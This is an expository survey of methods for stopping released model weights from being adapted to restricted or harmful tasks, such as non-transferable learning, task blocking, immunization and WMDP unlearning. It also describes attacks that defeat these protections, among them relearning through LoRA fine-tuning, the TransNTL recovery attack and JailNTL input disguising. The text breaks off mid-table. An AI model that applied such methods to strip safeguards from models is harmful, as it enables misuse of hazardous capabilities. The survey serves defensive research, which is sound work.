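# Restricting which tasks a released model can be adapted to

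## What it means to restrict adaptation, and how success is measured

When a developer publishes the weights of an AI model, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, anyone can download them, run the model and train it further. Many users want this freedom, but it also lets someone adapt a general-purpose model to a task its developer never intended. Since about 2021 researchers have looked for ways for developers to limit this by altering the weights before release, so that the model adapts badly to a chosen set of tasks and about as well as before to the rest. The approach has gone by several names, including non-transferable learning, task blocking and model immunization. It began as a way to protect commercial property, mostly in image classifiers, and later became a proposal for keeping dangerous capabilities out of openly released models.

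Whether a method for restricting adaptation works depends heavily on what the attacker is allowed to do and on the baseline used to judge the attacker's result.

### Why a new task is cheap

Developers usually train large models in two stages. Pre-training uses a huge, general collection of text or images and takes most of the computing power. Fine-tuning then trains the resulting weights further on a much smaller set of examples of one task, such as summarising court rulings. If the pre-trained weights are $\Phi_0$, fine-tuning ends at $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$. Finding the change $\Delta\Phi$ takes little computing power because $\Phi_0$ already encodes grammar, facts and visual features that the model would otherwise have to learn from the new examples.

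Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which for a large model still takes serious hardware. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, removed much of that cost with low-rank adapters. Their method freezes each pre-trained weight matrix $W_0$, of size $d \times k$, and learns only a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

The rank $r$ can be very small. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while the two thin matrices have 49,152 in total when $r = 2$. On GPT-3, the method cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and one configuration stored the whole adaptation in a 35-megabyte file. The method matched or beat the quality of full fine-tuning on the models that Hu and colleagues tried.

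So an attacker needs only modest equipment and can share the result as a small download. The attacker may not need much data either. In *IMMA*, Zheng and Yeh (2023) started with versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion from which an earlier method had erased one kind of object, such as parachutes or golf balls. After three passes of LoRA training over 20 pictures, the share of generated images that a classifier recognised as the erased object rose from 1.3% to 45.5%, averaged over ten objects. Recovering a suppressed capability like this is called relearning.

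### From protecting property to preventing misuse

Owners came to treat models as intellectual property because good models are expensive to train. *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Models* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists the threats as illegal copying, redistribution and abuse. The responses to these threats control different things, and the field still distinguishes them as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) did in *Non-Transferable Learning*.

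Ownership verification lets the maker of a stolen model prove where it came from, for instance through a watermark in the weights or an unusual response to a secret trigger. It does not stop anyone from using the copy. User authorization encrypts the weights so that only holders of a key can run the model. But a customer with the key can run it on any data, and if the key leaks, so can anyone who obtains it. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed also controlling which data the model works on, which they called applicability authorization. Their method, non-transferable learning (NTL), trains a model to be accurate on a source domain, the data its owner wants it used on, and to fail on a restricted domain.

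*Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) explains that the same training can be used both to prove ownership of a model and to control its applicability. For example, an owner can train a model to fail on images that carry a faint pixel pattern only the owner knows, and this unusual failure identifies the model in a dispute. If the owner instead trains it to fail on images without the pattern, the model is useless to anyone who can't add the pattern to their images.

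Wang and colleagues already noted that applicability authorization "goes far beyond IP protection". Their example was a company that trains a recommendation system on data from adults and wants it not to work for teenagers. To apply the same idea to misuse, the restricted domain has to be a harmful task, and the model has to keep failing at it after fine-tuning. The second requirement is much harder to meet. The original NTL targeted the performance of the model as shipped, and Hong and colleagues note that most later methods ignored attackers who fine-tune on the restricted data. Training meant to withstand such attackers is called non-fine-tunable learning.

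Safety researchers arrived at a similar idea. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) proposed task blocking, which makes a model no better a starting point for a harmful task than an untrained one. The paper was concerned with misuse rather than commercial rights, and its examples were governments identifying dissidents and drug-discovery systems repurposed to design nerve agents. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati and colleagues, 2024) described its problem as a version of domain authorization, limited to harmful domains and to training time.

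Hong and colleagues go further and claim that every existing NTL method can defend a language model if one treats the alignment data as the source domain and the harmful data as the restricted one. The formulas do seem to allow this, but there is little evidence that the methods would all succeed in practice. Of the eleven methods they tabulate, ten work on images, and nine assume that both domains share the same set of labels, which harmful and harmless instructions do not.

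### One move for the defender, many for the attacker

All this work assumes that the defender has full access to the model until release and can do nothing afterwards. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this setting in detail. Before release, the defender picks some harmful data as a stand-in for the attacker's. The defender may also rehearse the attack by running a fine-tuning procedure, called the simulated attacker, against the model and adjusting the weights to defeat it. The defender knows neither the dataset nor the method that the real attacker will use. The real attacker has the weights, chooses the data and the training settings, and may alter the weights before training starts. An adaptive attacker is one who knows how the protection works and uses this freedom to get around it.

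A company that keeps its weights and sells fine-tuning through an online service can inspect the data and test the result, but a developer that releases its weights cannot. Releasing the weights also makes the usual add-on safeguards nearly worthless. Users can ignore a licence, and Henderson and colleagues point to a forum post on how to remove Stable Diffusion's output filter in five seconds. They also argue that this setting includes developers who never meant to publish their weights. Meta shared its Llama model only by agreement, and the weights soon appeared on BitTorrent.

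Attackers vary in what data they can get. Hong and colleagues sort them accordingly:

- Some hold only source data, the harmless kind that the model already handles well. It sounds like no threat, yet a tailored attack with less than a tenth of the source data has undone some NTL protections.
- Others have restricted data without labels, such as a folder of images with no record of what each one shows.
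- The best equipped have labelled restricted data and can simply fine-tune on it. For a language model this would be a set of harmful requests with good answers.

Rosati and colleagues assume an attacker who has enough data but lacks the computing power to train a large language model from scratch. This assumption is reasonable for most attackers, and protections of this kind depend on it, because no change to the weights can stop someone from overwriting them with random numbers and starting again. A protection can at most remove the head start that pre-training gave. This is why Henderson and colleagues chose training from scratch as their benchmark, which a blocked model meets if the attacker would rather start from scratch than adapt it.

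Training from scratch is a fair yardstick for a small image classifier. For a large language model it is very demanding, because training from scratch costs so much that a defence could fall far short of that standard and still be too expensive for most attackers to break. In another respect the yardstick is too lenient. Henderson and colleagues observe that restrictions on access fail once a single equally capable model is openly available, and the same is true of restrictions in the weights. An attacker who can download an equally capable unprotected model has no reason to train one from scratch or to attack the protected one.

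### Putting numbers on the head start

Henderson and colleagues give two formulas, one for attackers who are short of data and one for attackers who are short of computing power. The first compares the released weights $\theta$ with random weights $\theta^r$ when the attacker has $n$ examples, $D_n$, of the harmful task:

$$\mathcal{E}^{n}_{\text{data}}(\theta) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta^{r}, D_n)\big)$$

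Here $\mathcal{M}$ is a score such as accuracy, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of fine-tuning procedures that the attacker has the resources to try. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker with 100 examples can reach 85% accuracy from ordinary pre-trained weights and 60% from random ones. The data advantage is 25 points. If the attacker's best result from a protected model is 62%, the advantage falls to 2 points. Complete blocking would bring it to zero or below. Henderson and colleagues then average over several values of $n$.

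The maximum over $\mathcal{F}$ is the part of the formula that matters most in practice, because a weak search by the evaluator can produce the same result as a strong defence. Suppose the defender tried only one learning rate (the size of each training step) and recorded the 62%, while a rate ten times higher would have given 80%. The true advantage is then 20 points, and the model has very little protection.

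With plentiful data even a random start may reach high accuracy, and the data advantage vanishes without any protection at all. What pre-training saves in that case is computation, so the second formula fixes a level of performance $p$ and compares the cost $C$ of reaching it:

$$\mathcal{E}^{p}_{\text{compute}}(\theta) = C(\mathcal{F}, \theta^{r}, p) - C(\mathcal{F}, \theta, p)$$

If reaching 80% accuracy takes 1,000 hours on a graphics processor from random weights and 10 hours from ordinary pre-trained ones, the compute advantage is 990 hours. A protection that raises the attacker's training time from 10 hours to 400 makes the attack take forty times as much compute, but it fails by the standard of task blocking because an advantage of 600 hours remains. Which measure matters more depends on how much compute the attacker has. Henderson and colleagues tested only the data version, on a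 small language model, and left the compute version for later.

Work on image generators mostly uses another measure, the similarity gap ratio (SGR). Zheng and Yeh introduced it to compare two sets of generated pictures, one from a protected model and one from an unprotected model after the same attack, by how closely each resembles reference images of the blocked subject. Li, Wang and colleagues state it for any kind of model:

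$$\text{SGR} = \frac{U(M_{\text{prim}}) - U(M_{\text{immu}})}{U(M_{\text{prim}})} \times 100$$

$U(M)$ is performance on the harmful task after the attacker has adapted model $M$. $M_{\text{prim}}$ is the original model and $M_{\text{immu}}$ is the protected one. If the attacker's pictures score 0.60 for similarity without protection and 0.45 with it, the SGR is 25. If they score 0.63 with protection, the SGR is −5, because the attacker did better with the protected model than with the original.

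SGR does not account for how well the attacker could do by training from scratch, so it can suggest good protection even when the attacker keeps most of the head start. Take a classification task on which the attacker gets 80% from the original model, 60% from the protected one and 20% from scratch. The SGR is again 25%, but the data advantage is still 40 points. SGR also depends on the metric used to compute it. For eight artists' styles, Zheng and Yeh report an average SGR of 5.5% when similarity is measured with an image network called CLIP and 23.35% when it is measured with another, DINO. SGR values from different papers are comparable only if they use the same metric and the same length of attack.

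A model that learns nothing would have an excellent SGR, so Zheng and Yeh added a second metric, the relative similarity gap ratio. It compares the protected model's output with the unprotected model's after both have been trained on a permitted subject, and again after both have been trained on the blocked one. The ratio is high when the two models' pictures are similar for permitted subjects but not for the blocked subject.

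### The immunization conditions

Rosati and colleagues tried to say what a complete defence of a language model would need. They list four conditions, and the main one is resistance. Let $f$ measure how harmful the model's output is, let $\phi$ be the most harm that the defender will accept, and let $M^*_{\theta[t]}$ be the immunized model after $t$ steps of harmful training. Strong resistance means

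$$f\big(M^*_{\theta[t]}, D_{\text{harmful}}\big) \le \phi \quad \text{for every } t,$$

however long the attacker goes on. Weak resistance only asks that crossing the threshold take as many steps as possible, ideally more than the attacker can pay for. If an ordinary model crosses it after 50 steps and an immunized one after 5,000, the defender has bought a factor of a hundred. Strong resistance makes sense only for a fixed kind of training, in this case ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Against someone free to wipe the weights and start over, nothing has it.

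Stability requires that, before any fine-tuning, the immunized model do about as well as the original on harmless tasks: $g(M^*_{\theta[0]}, D_{\text{ref}}) \approx g(M_{\theta[0]}, D_{\text{ref}})$, where $g$ measures general ability and $D_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference dataset. Rosati and colleagues add that immunization should not make the model easier to trick with prompts.

Generalization means that the defense holds even though the defender doesn't know what data the attacker will use. In the easier, in-domain form, the defender immunizes the model with one set of toxic texts and the attacker trains it on others. In the harder, cross-domain form, the defender immunizes the model with toxic texts and the attacker trains it on a different kind of harmful data, such as answers to criminal questions. They consider it an open question how much cross-domain generalization one can realistically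 expect.

The last condition, trainability, requires that the immunized model learn a harmless task about as well as the original and in a similar number of steps. Rosati and colleagues call it optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still safe from harmful fine-tuning, but they warn that well-meaning users would then have a strong reason to break the defence. Li, Wang and colleagues call the same property benign adaptability and make it one of their three requirements. This seems the better choice, because publishing a model's weights loses much of its purpose if the model resists all adaptation.

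The paper also advises evaluators to test learning rates ranging from too low for the model to learn anything to high enough to wreck it, train for many passes over large datasets, attempt adaptive attacks against their own defence, and report the conditions under which it breaks. Later work often uses the broader term "tamper resistance", meaning the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights.

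### Refusal, unlearning and the WMDP test

Most chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to train the model. This changes how the model responds but leaves its knowledge largely intact. A clever prompt can get around the refusal, and a little fine-tuning can remove it. Blocking a capability is more ambitious, because even if an attacker gets past every refusal, the model should still be unable to do the task and slow to learn it. The resistance condition covers both cases, but getting a model to answer again takes far less training than teaching it virology, so an experiment that counts refusals after an attack can't replace one that tests knowledge.

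Unlearning, which sits between the two, is further training that removes particular knowledge from a finished model. It began as a response to privacy law, with the goal of making a model behave as if it had never seen certain records. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applied it to whole fields of hazardous knowledge. They computed how the model's internal activity differs between a prompt calling it a novice in a field such as bioterrorism and a prompt calling it an expert. They then trained it so that hazardous text produced novice-like activity while ordinary text produced the same activity as before. On a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on their biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%, while accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity could barely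 recover the answers. Yet Li, Pan and colleagues state that their method does not prevent relearning in open models. In the notation above, it lowers performance at $t = 0$ but may not keep it low at the later $t$ that matters to an attacker.

The questions come from the benchmark in the paper's title, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which has become a standard measure of hazardous knowledge. The paper describes 4,157 four-choice questions. The public set now has 3,668, according to *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026): 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Publishing truly dangerous questions would help people who want to do harm, so the public questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge. Another 122 biology questions were held back as too sensitive. Models scored about the same on those as on the public ones,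 both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the public set is a good proxy for hazardous knowledge.

WMDP measures knowledge with little interference from refusals. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) attributes this to the mildness of the questions. It scores a model by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D, so even a model about to refuse yields an answer. Asking for a single letter also suppresses refusals. Refusal training should therefore hardly change a WMDP score, and a low score suggests that the model lacks the knowledge.

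Models can answer some of the test's questions without reading them, which could distort measurements of relearning. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that three models all answered 405 of the 1,273 biology questions correctly, almost one in three, when shown only the answer choices. If the three had guessed independently at random, they would all have been right on about one question in 64. The other 868 questions form a more robust subset. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) measures relearning as the number of steps an attacker must fine-tune on 1,020 WMDP biology questions before accuracy on 255 others passes 60%. Some of that recovery could come from learning patterns in how the questions were written rather than learning biology.

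Even an accurate score is only indirect evidence of danger. Li, Pan and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model probably can't help much, but they don't take a high score as proof that it is unsafe, because the model may be unable to combine facts into a working sequence of steps. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly cautions that the chemistry questions don't test whether a model would give hazardous help in conversation or carry out a multistep task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues for measuring harmful uplift instead, meaning the advantage that a determined user gains over documents, search engines and software already available. That baseline should also include other open models, four of which score between 78% and 86% on the biology questions in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026).

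## Training a model to fail outside its authorised data

Non-transferable learning (NTL) trains a classifier to give right answers on the source domain and wrong ones on the restricted domain. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the two domains contain the same kinds of object and differ only in how the pictures look. The source might be handwritten digits on a plain background, and the restricted domain the same digits on busy, coloured backgrounds. A model that can recognise a 7 in the source domain has already learned most of what it needs to recognise one in the restricted domain, so NTL has to stop it from applying that learning to restricted images.

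### The loss function, piece by piece

Wang and colleagues divide the network in two. A feature extractor $\Phi$ converts an image into a list of numbers, its features, and a small classifier $\Omega$ on top converts the features into a probability for each label. Call the error on the source domain $L_S$, and the error on the restricted domain, or on whatever data stands in for it during training, $L_A$. Both errors are Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences, which are zero when the predicted probabilities match the true label and grow without limit as the probability of the true label shrinks. The simplest version of the method minimises

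$$L^* = L_S - \min(\beta,\; \alpha \cdot L_A)$$

Minimising this lowers $L_S$ and raises $L_A$. The factor $\alpha$, 0.1 in the experiments, sets how much errors on the restricted domain count. The cap $\beta$, set to 1, is needed because $L_S$ can't fall below zero, while $L_A$ can rise without limit. Without the cap, training could always lower the total by making the model more confidently wrong about restricted images, and would end up doing that instead of improving it on source images. Once $\alpha L_A$ reaches 1, further errors on restricted images no longer lower the total, so training can lower it only by reducing $L_S$.

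This version has a weakness, which Wang and colleagues point out themselves. Training can satisfy it by changing little more than the classifier, so that $\Phi$ still extracts much the same features from both domains. An attacker could then retrain the classifier on a few labelled restricted images and have a working model. They therefore added a term that pushes the two domains' features apart. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistical distance between two collections of points. With $z$ and $z'$ standing for feature vectors, and the subscripts S and A for the domain each comes from,

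$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}_{S,S}\big[e^{-\|z-z'\|^2}\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{S,A}\big[e^{-\|z-z'\|^2}\big] + \mathbb{E}_{A,A}\big[e^{-\|z-z'\|^2}\big]$$

Each exponential is near 1 when two feature vectors lie close together and near 0 when they lie far apart. The first and last terms are large when each domain forms a tight cluster, and the middle term is small when the clusters are distant from each other, so MMD is highest when both are true. Scaled and capped in the same way, it becomes $L_{dis} = \min(\beta', \alpha' \cdot \text{MMD})$, again with values of 1 and 0.1, and the full loss is

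$$L = L_S - \min(\beta,\; \alpha \cdot L_A \cdot L_{dis})$$

Multiplying the two terms makes the effect of each depend on the other. Suppose that $L_S = 0.2$, $L_A = 20$ and $L_{dis} = 0.2$. The product is $0.1 \times 20 \times 0.2 = 0.4$, and subtracting it from $L_S$ gives a total of −0.2. If $L_A$ rises to 60, the product would be 1.2, but it is capped at 1, so the total is −0.8. If the features of the two domains coincide, $L_{dis}$ is zero and the total stays at 0.2 however wrong the answers are, so changing the classifier alone no longer lowers the total.

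The exact settings affect accuracy more on the source domain than on the restricted one. One test used STL-10 as the source domain and CIFAR-10 as the restricted domain. Both are collections of small photographs of animals and vehicles. With $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 0.5, accuracy on the restricted images stayed between 8.7% and 12.2%, about the same as random guessing, while source accuracy varied between 82.9% and 88.0%.

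### What the information argument establishes

NTL's loss derives from the information bottleneck, a theory of what good features should contain. Under this theory, features should keep only what helps predict the label. They should discard any "nuisance", meaning something that changes how an image looks without changing what it shows, such as the domain. NTL instead aims for features that depend heavily on the domain.

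Let $I(a;b)$ be the mutual information between $a$ and $b$, the amount that knowing one reveals about the other. For an image $x$ with features $z$, label $y$ and domain $n$, Wang and colleagues prove that

$$I(z;x) - I(z;y\,|\,n) \ge I(z;n)$$

The proof uses the fact that the network computes the features from the image alone. The features therefore can't carry more information about the label and domain together than they carry about the image, which gives $I(z;x) \ge I(z;y,n)$. The right-hand side splits into $I(z;n) + I(z;y\,|\,n)$, and rearranging gives the result. If the features hold less information about the label, the bound allows them to hold more about the domain. Raising $L_A$ is meant to reduce the label information on restricted images, but this only allows more domain information, and the MMD term pushes the features to carry it. When Wang and colleagues trained a separate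 network to guess the domain from the features, the estimated $I(z;n)$ did rise during training on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits.

This helps explain the design, but it is weak evidence that information about the label disappears. With two equally large domains, the identity of the domain is at most one bit of information, and a ten-way label is about 3.3 bits. A list of several hundred numbers has room for both. A high error also doesn't imply that the information is gone. A classifier that answers every digit with the next one up, so that each 3 becomes a 4, has an enormous error, yet anyone who spots the rule can subtract one and recover every label. This classifier is a counterexample to a theorem stated by Wang and colleagues, that a larger KL error means less information about the label.

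### Known and unknown restricted domains

The method has two versions. In the target-specified version, the owner has samples from the restricted domain and trains the model to fail on them. In the source-only version, the owner wants the model to fail on everything except the source domain, and therefore has to generate examples from outside that domain.

Wang and colleagues do this with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Their generator receives random noise and a label, and their discriminator also predicts each image's label. Once the generator can imitate the source domain, they freeze the discriminator and train the generator to move its images away from the real ones, until the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets of features reaches a chosen distance. A second term penalises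 the generator if the discriminator can no longer recognise the label, because images that have drifted into noise would teach the model nothing about unfamiliar-looking digits, for example.

They repeat this for five distances, from 0.1 to 0.5. Following the gradient alone would move all the generated images in similar directions, so they also freeze progressively larger parts of the generator, which forces the change to come from different layers. This gives four directions at each of the five distances, or twenty artificial neighbours of the source domain. They then train the model to fail on these neighbours, treating them as the restricted domain, hoping it will also fail on domains further away.

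### Results on digits and objects

Wang and colleagues tested five collections of digits: MNIST; USPS, scanned from envelopes; SVHN, house numbers from street photographs; MNIST-M, which puts MNIST digits on varied backgrounds; and SYN-D, synthetic digits against noisy scenes. They used each collection as the source, with each of the others restricted in turn. They started from networks already trained on the large ImageNet collection, trained them on 8,000 images from each digit collection used, and averaged the results of three runs.

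In the target-specified version, accuracy on restricted digits was between 6.8% and 19.1% in all twenty pairings, where guessing gives 10%. Source accuracy dropped by one or two percentage points. In the most striking case, with MNIST-M as the source, a normally trained model had 97.0% accuracy on plain MNIST digits, which are easier than its own training data, but accuracy after NTL was 11.7%.

The source-only version worked nearly as well without using any restricted data. Accuracy on the same pairing fell from 97.0% to 14.7%, and nineteen of the twenty pairings ended below 21%. The exception was a model trained on SYN-D, which still classified 39.2% of MNIST digits correctly, down from 60.4%.

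The results on objects were similar. VisDA has twelve kinds of object, with computer-rendered images as the source and photographs as the restricted domain. With normal training, one network reached 93.4% accuracy on the renderings and 45.2% on the photographs. With target-specified NTL it reached 92.8% and 8.9%, and with source-only NTL it reached 92.4% and 11.3%. With STL-10 as the source, source-only NTL reached 84.9% on STL-10 and 10.2% on CIFAR-10.

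Later tests showed that the original method can fail even without an attack. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Non-Transferable Representation Learning by Harnessing Content and Style*, repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10 as the source and STL-10 restricted. With images 64 pixels wide, accuracy on STL-10 dropped from 67.6% to 9.9%. With images 32 pixels wide, it dropped only from 61.6% to 49.6%, and the source-only version produced no restriction, with accuracy at 63.5%. On OfficeHome, a harder collection with many more categories, target-specified NTL lowered accuracy on 64-pixel clip art only from 31.6% to 22.3%.

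The supplement to *Authorize-on-Demand* (2026) reports results for a much stronger starting model, the image-and-text model CLIP, on photographs of office objects from three sources: Amazon listings, a digital SLR camera and a webcam. With the SLR images authorised, NTL cut accuracy on webcam images from 98.8% to 8.8%. With the webcam images authorised, accuracy on SLR images fell only from 92.5% to 91.3%. Both tests used the same two domains, so the similarity between them can't fully explain how well the restriction works, and an owner would have to test each direction separately.

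### A pattern that unlocks the model

Wang and colleagues made the pixel pattern that works as a password by adding a fixed amount to the red value of every pixel whose row or column number is even, which alters three quarters of the pixels. On a scale that runs to 255, the amount was 20 for the simplest digits, 80 for CIFAR-10, STL-10 and the more cluttered digits, and 100 for VisDA.

For applicability authorization, the source domain consists of source images with the pattern. The restricted domain consists of the same images without the pattern, plus the generator's artificial neighbours with and without it. This trains the model to perform well only when an image is of the right kind and carries the right pattern.

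With MNIST as the source, the model correctly classified 98.5% of patterned digits and 11.6% of unpatterned ones. The corresponding figures were 85.9% and 11.5% for CIFAR-10, and 93.2% and 20.9% for the VisDA renderings. The second requirement, that the image be of the right kind, was enforced less reliably. A model authorised for patterned CIFAR-10 images also classified 42.3% of patterned STL-10 images correctly, and one authorised for patterned MNIST-M digits classified 42.7% of patterned MNIST digits correctly. A customer who knows the pattern can therefore get some use out of the model on data the owner never approved.

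The pattern is also an easy password to steal, because anyone who sees one image before and after the pattern is applied can work out the rule. Wang and colleagues showed that a model can depend on such a pattern, but they left forgery for future work and did not show that a determined outsider couldn't reproduce it.

### What the variants change

Most later methods still use one objective for the source domain and an opposing one for the restricted domain. They differ in how they treat restricted data and in how much data the owner needs. The table follows the classification in Hong and colleagues' survey.

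| Method | What training does with restricted data | Labels for restricted data | Source data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | Maximises error and separates the features | Needed | Needed |
| CUTI-domain | Maximises error, also on restricted images restyled to look like the source | Needed | Needed |
| H-NTL | Makes predictions depend only on style | Needed | Needed |
| DSO | Trains towards wrong labels | Not needed | Needed |
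| UNTL | Separates the features, with help from a domain classifier | Not needed | Needed |
| MAP | Maximises disagreement with the model's own guesses | Not needed | Not needed |

CUTI-domain, from 2023, addresses images that fall between the two domains. It combines the content of a restricted image with the visual style of the source domain, and trains the model to fail on both the hybrid and the original restricted image. It does not use the MMD term. Training on the hybrids extends the region where the model fails to the edge of the source domain, which makes the restriction look stronger in ordinary tests but also helps attackers.

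H-NTL starts from a criticism of the original. Hong and colleagues imagine a wildlife park that trains a classifier on camels and sheep in the wild and doesn't want a zoo to use it. Ideally, the model would identify the animals by shape in the wild and respond only to the surroundings in a zoo. But wild camels mostly appear in deserts and wild sheep on grass. A method that only lowers statistical dependence between domains can produce a model that identifies camels by sand and makes mistakes on the park's own pictures whenever the scenery changes.

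H-NTL separates an image's content from its style before training the protected model. One encoder produces a content code, from which a classifier must predict the label. Another produces a style code, from which a second classifier must predict the domain. A decoder must be able to rebuild the image from both codes. The protected model is then trained to match the label classifier's output, which is computed from the content code for source images and from the style code, which has little to do with the label, for restricted images. On the 64-pixel clip art from OfficeHome, H-NTL cut accuracy on restricted images to 6.7%, while the original method got no lower than 22.3%. Its source accuracy was slightly higher than with normal training. When only source data is available, H-NTL replaces the generator with simple alterations, such as blurring and inverting bright pixels, and treats the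 altered images as restricted.

Wang, Chi and colleagues (2023) propose DSO in *Domain Specified Optimization for Deployment Authorization* because they regard labelling images from every domain an owner might want to block as prohibitive. According to the *Appendix of Domain Specified Optimization* (2023), the method reweights the source images to imitate a shift in the data, searches for the worst such shift within a set distance, and trains the model towards wrong labels on the shifted data. The wrong label can be as simple as the correct one plus one. Unlike maximising an error, fitting a wrong label has a natural end point, and the survey by Hong and colleagues notes that objectives of this type converge better. DSO shares the drawback described earlier, since an attacker could undo the protection by subtracting one if a model learned the plus-one rule exactly.

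UNTL applies the idea to text classification. It uses MMD to push the features of authorised and restricted text apart. It also trains a small classifier to identify the domain from those features, which encourages the main network to make the two domains easy to distinguish. Training doesn't depend on whether answers about restricted text are correct, so that text can be unlabelled.

MAP is for an owner who has a finished model but no longer has its training data. It generates substitute source images, uses the model's own predictions on restricted images as provisional labels, and trains the model to move its predictions away from those labels.

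### Restoring accuracy with source data alone

Wang and colleagues tried to break their own protection by applying six watermark-removal methods to models trained to fail on patterned images, the setup used to prove ownership. Four methods fine-tuned the model for 200 passes on 30% of the training data, one wrote a new watermark over the old one, and one deleted 70% of the weights. Accuracy on patterned images never rose above 16.3%. These tests suggested that an attacker with only source data could not undo NTL, although one with labelled restricted data can do so by ordinary fine-tuning.

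Training a model to fail on a target domain can also make it less accurate on images that belong to neither the source nor the target domain. *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile* (Hong, Shen and Liu, 2024) tested this by adding random noise to MNIST digits, the source domain of models trained to fail on MNIST-M. At a moderate level of noise, a normally trained model still read 95.6% of the digits correctly, while the NTL model read 66.1% and the CUTI-domain model 9.1%. This unintended failure harms legitimate users, whose images are rarely as clean as the training set, and it also makes the paper's attack possible.

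Protected models assigned nearly all restricted images to a single class with extreme confidence, as one would expect from a loss that rewards confident errors. They did the same with slightly noisy source images. Hong and colleagues traced this to the shape of the loss around the trained weights, which lie in a very sharp minimum on the source domain but a much flatter region on the restricted domain. Flat regions tend to go with behaviour that generalises, so in effect the model fails by default and works only on images very close to the clean source images.

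It follows that an attacker doesn't need restricted images to provoke the restricted behaviour. Slightly damaged source images will do. The attack, TransNTL, makes such images by adding noise, multiplying by noise or blurring. It then fine-tunes the model to give the same answer for the damaged image as for the clean one:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[L_{ce}(f_\theta(x), y)\big] + \lambda \max_{p \in P} \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}\big(f_\theta(p(x)),\, f_\theta(x)\big)\big]$$

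The first term trains the model on the source images $x$ and their labels $y$ in the usual way. The second finds the type of damage $p$, from a collection $P$, that changes the model's answers the most, and reduces that change by using the model's own answers on clean images as targets. A further step, sharpness-aware minimisation, flattens the sharp valley in the loss by looking for weights where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

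With 10% of the source data, TransNTL raised accuracy on STL-10 from 10.1% to 49.7% for a model protected by NTL, and from 9.9% to 62.3% for one protected by CUTI-domain. An unprotected model scores 68.5%. In the opposite direction, with CIFAR-10 restricted, the CUTI-domain model rose from 10.2% to 65.2%, slightly above the unprotected model's 62.4%. In the ten tests where the restricted domain was another collection of images, source accuracy fell by 0.3 to 4.6 points. Plain fine-tuning on the same source images had almost no effect (10.1% before and after on STL-10), so the improvement depended on the damaged images. Flattening the valley added another three to six points in the cases where Hong and colleagues measured it separately.

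The protections based on patterns could also be broken. The biggest gain in accuracy, 71.7 points, was on VisDA, where a CUTI-domain model trained to fail on patterned images went from 17.6% to 89.3% on those images. An owner who relied on that failure to prove ownership would have lost the evidence. Applicability authorization was only partly broken. For a CUTI-domain model authorised only for patterned CIFAR-10 images, accuracy on everything else rose from 37.2% to 63.4%, compared with 71.9% with no protection.

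Hong and colleagues also proposed a repair that builds the attack into the defence. While training the protected model, the owner adds the second term of the formula above, so that damaged source images already get the same answers as clean ones and the attacker has nothing left to fix. They applied it to CUTI-domain, the weaker of the two methods under attack. With CIFAR-10 as the source, restricted accuracy was 10.0% both before and after TransNTL. On VisDA, the attack still raised it from 7.0% to 23.6%, compared with 31.2% for the unrepaired method and 34.0% for a model with no protection. The repair therefore preserved less than half of the restriction on VisDA.

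There are two reasons to doubt that the repair would hold up more widely. It trains the model on a fixed collection of damage types, so an attacker has reason to look for one outside the collection. It also conflicts with the source-only setting, where the owner wants the model to fail on anything that departs from the source domain. H-NTL, for example, trains the model to fail on blurred source images, while the repair requires it to succeed on them. An owner would have to decide how much change still counts as the source domain.

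### Disguising the input

Unlike TransNTL, which changes the weights, the JailNTL attack changes only the images (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2025, *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising*). It was meant for models behind an online service, where the attacker can only submit an image and read the scores for each label, but anyone who has downloaded a released model can do the same.

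The attacker needs a small sample of authorised images and a set of unlabelled restricted ones. The attacker uses them to train a translation network that redraws a restricted image in the style of the authorised domain. A discriminator learns to distinguish the redrawn images from authentic authorised ones, and the translator learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies. This alone could produce convincing pictures of the wrong object, so a second network must turn each redrawn image back into the original, pixel by pixel, which is possible only if the translator has kept the content. The attack also trains the same pair of networks in the other direction.

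JailNTL also uses the protected model's behaviour as a guide. Protected models are abnormally confident about restricted images and put nearly all of them in one class, so the attacker adjusts the translator until the model's confidence and spread of answers resemble those for authorised images. Without the weights, the attacker can't calculate these adjustments and has to estimate them by making small changes to the input.

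Xiang and colleagues compared their attack with TransNTL, using only 1% of the authorised data. That is 80 images if the source set has 8,000, as in the original NTL experiments. The table gives percentage accuracy on the restricted domain.

| Source → restricted | Protection | Before attack | TransNTL | JailNTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
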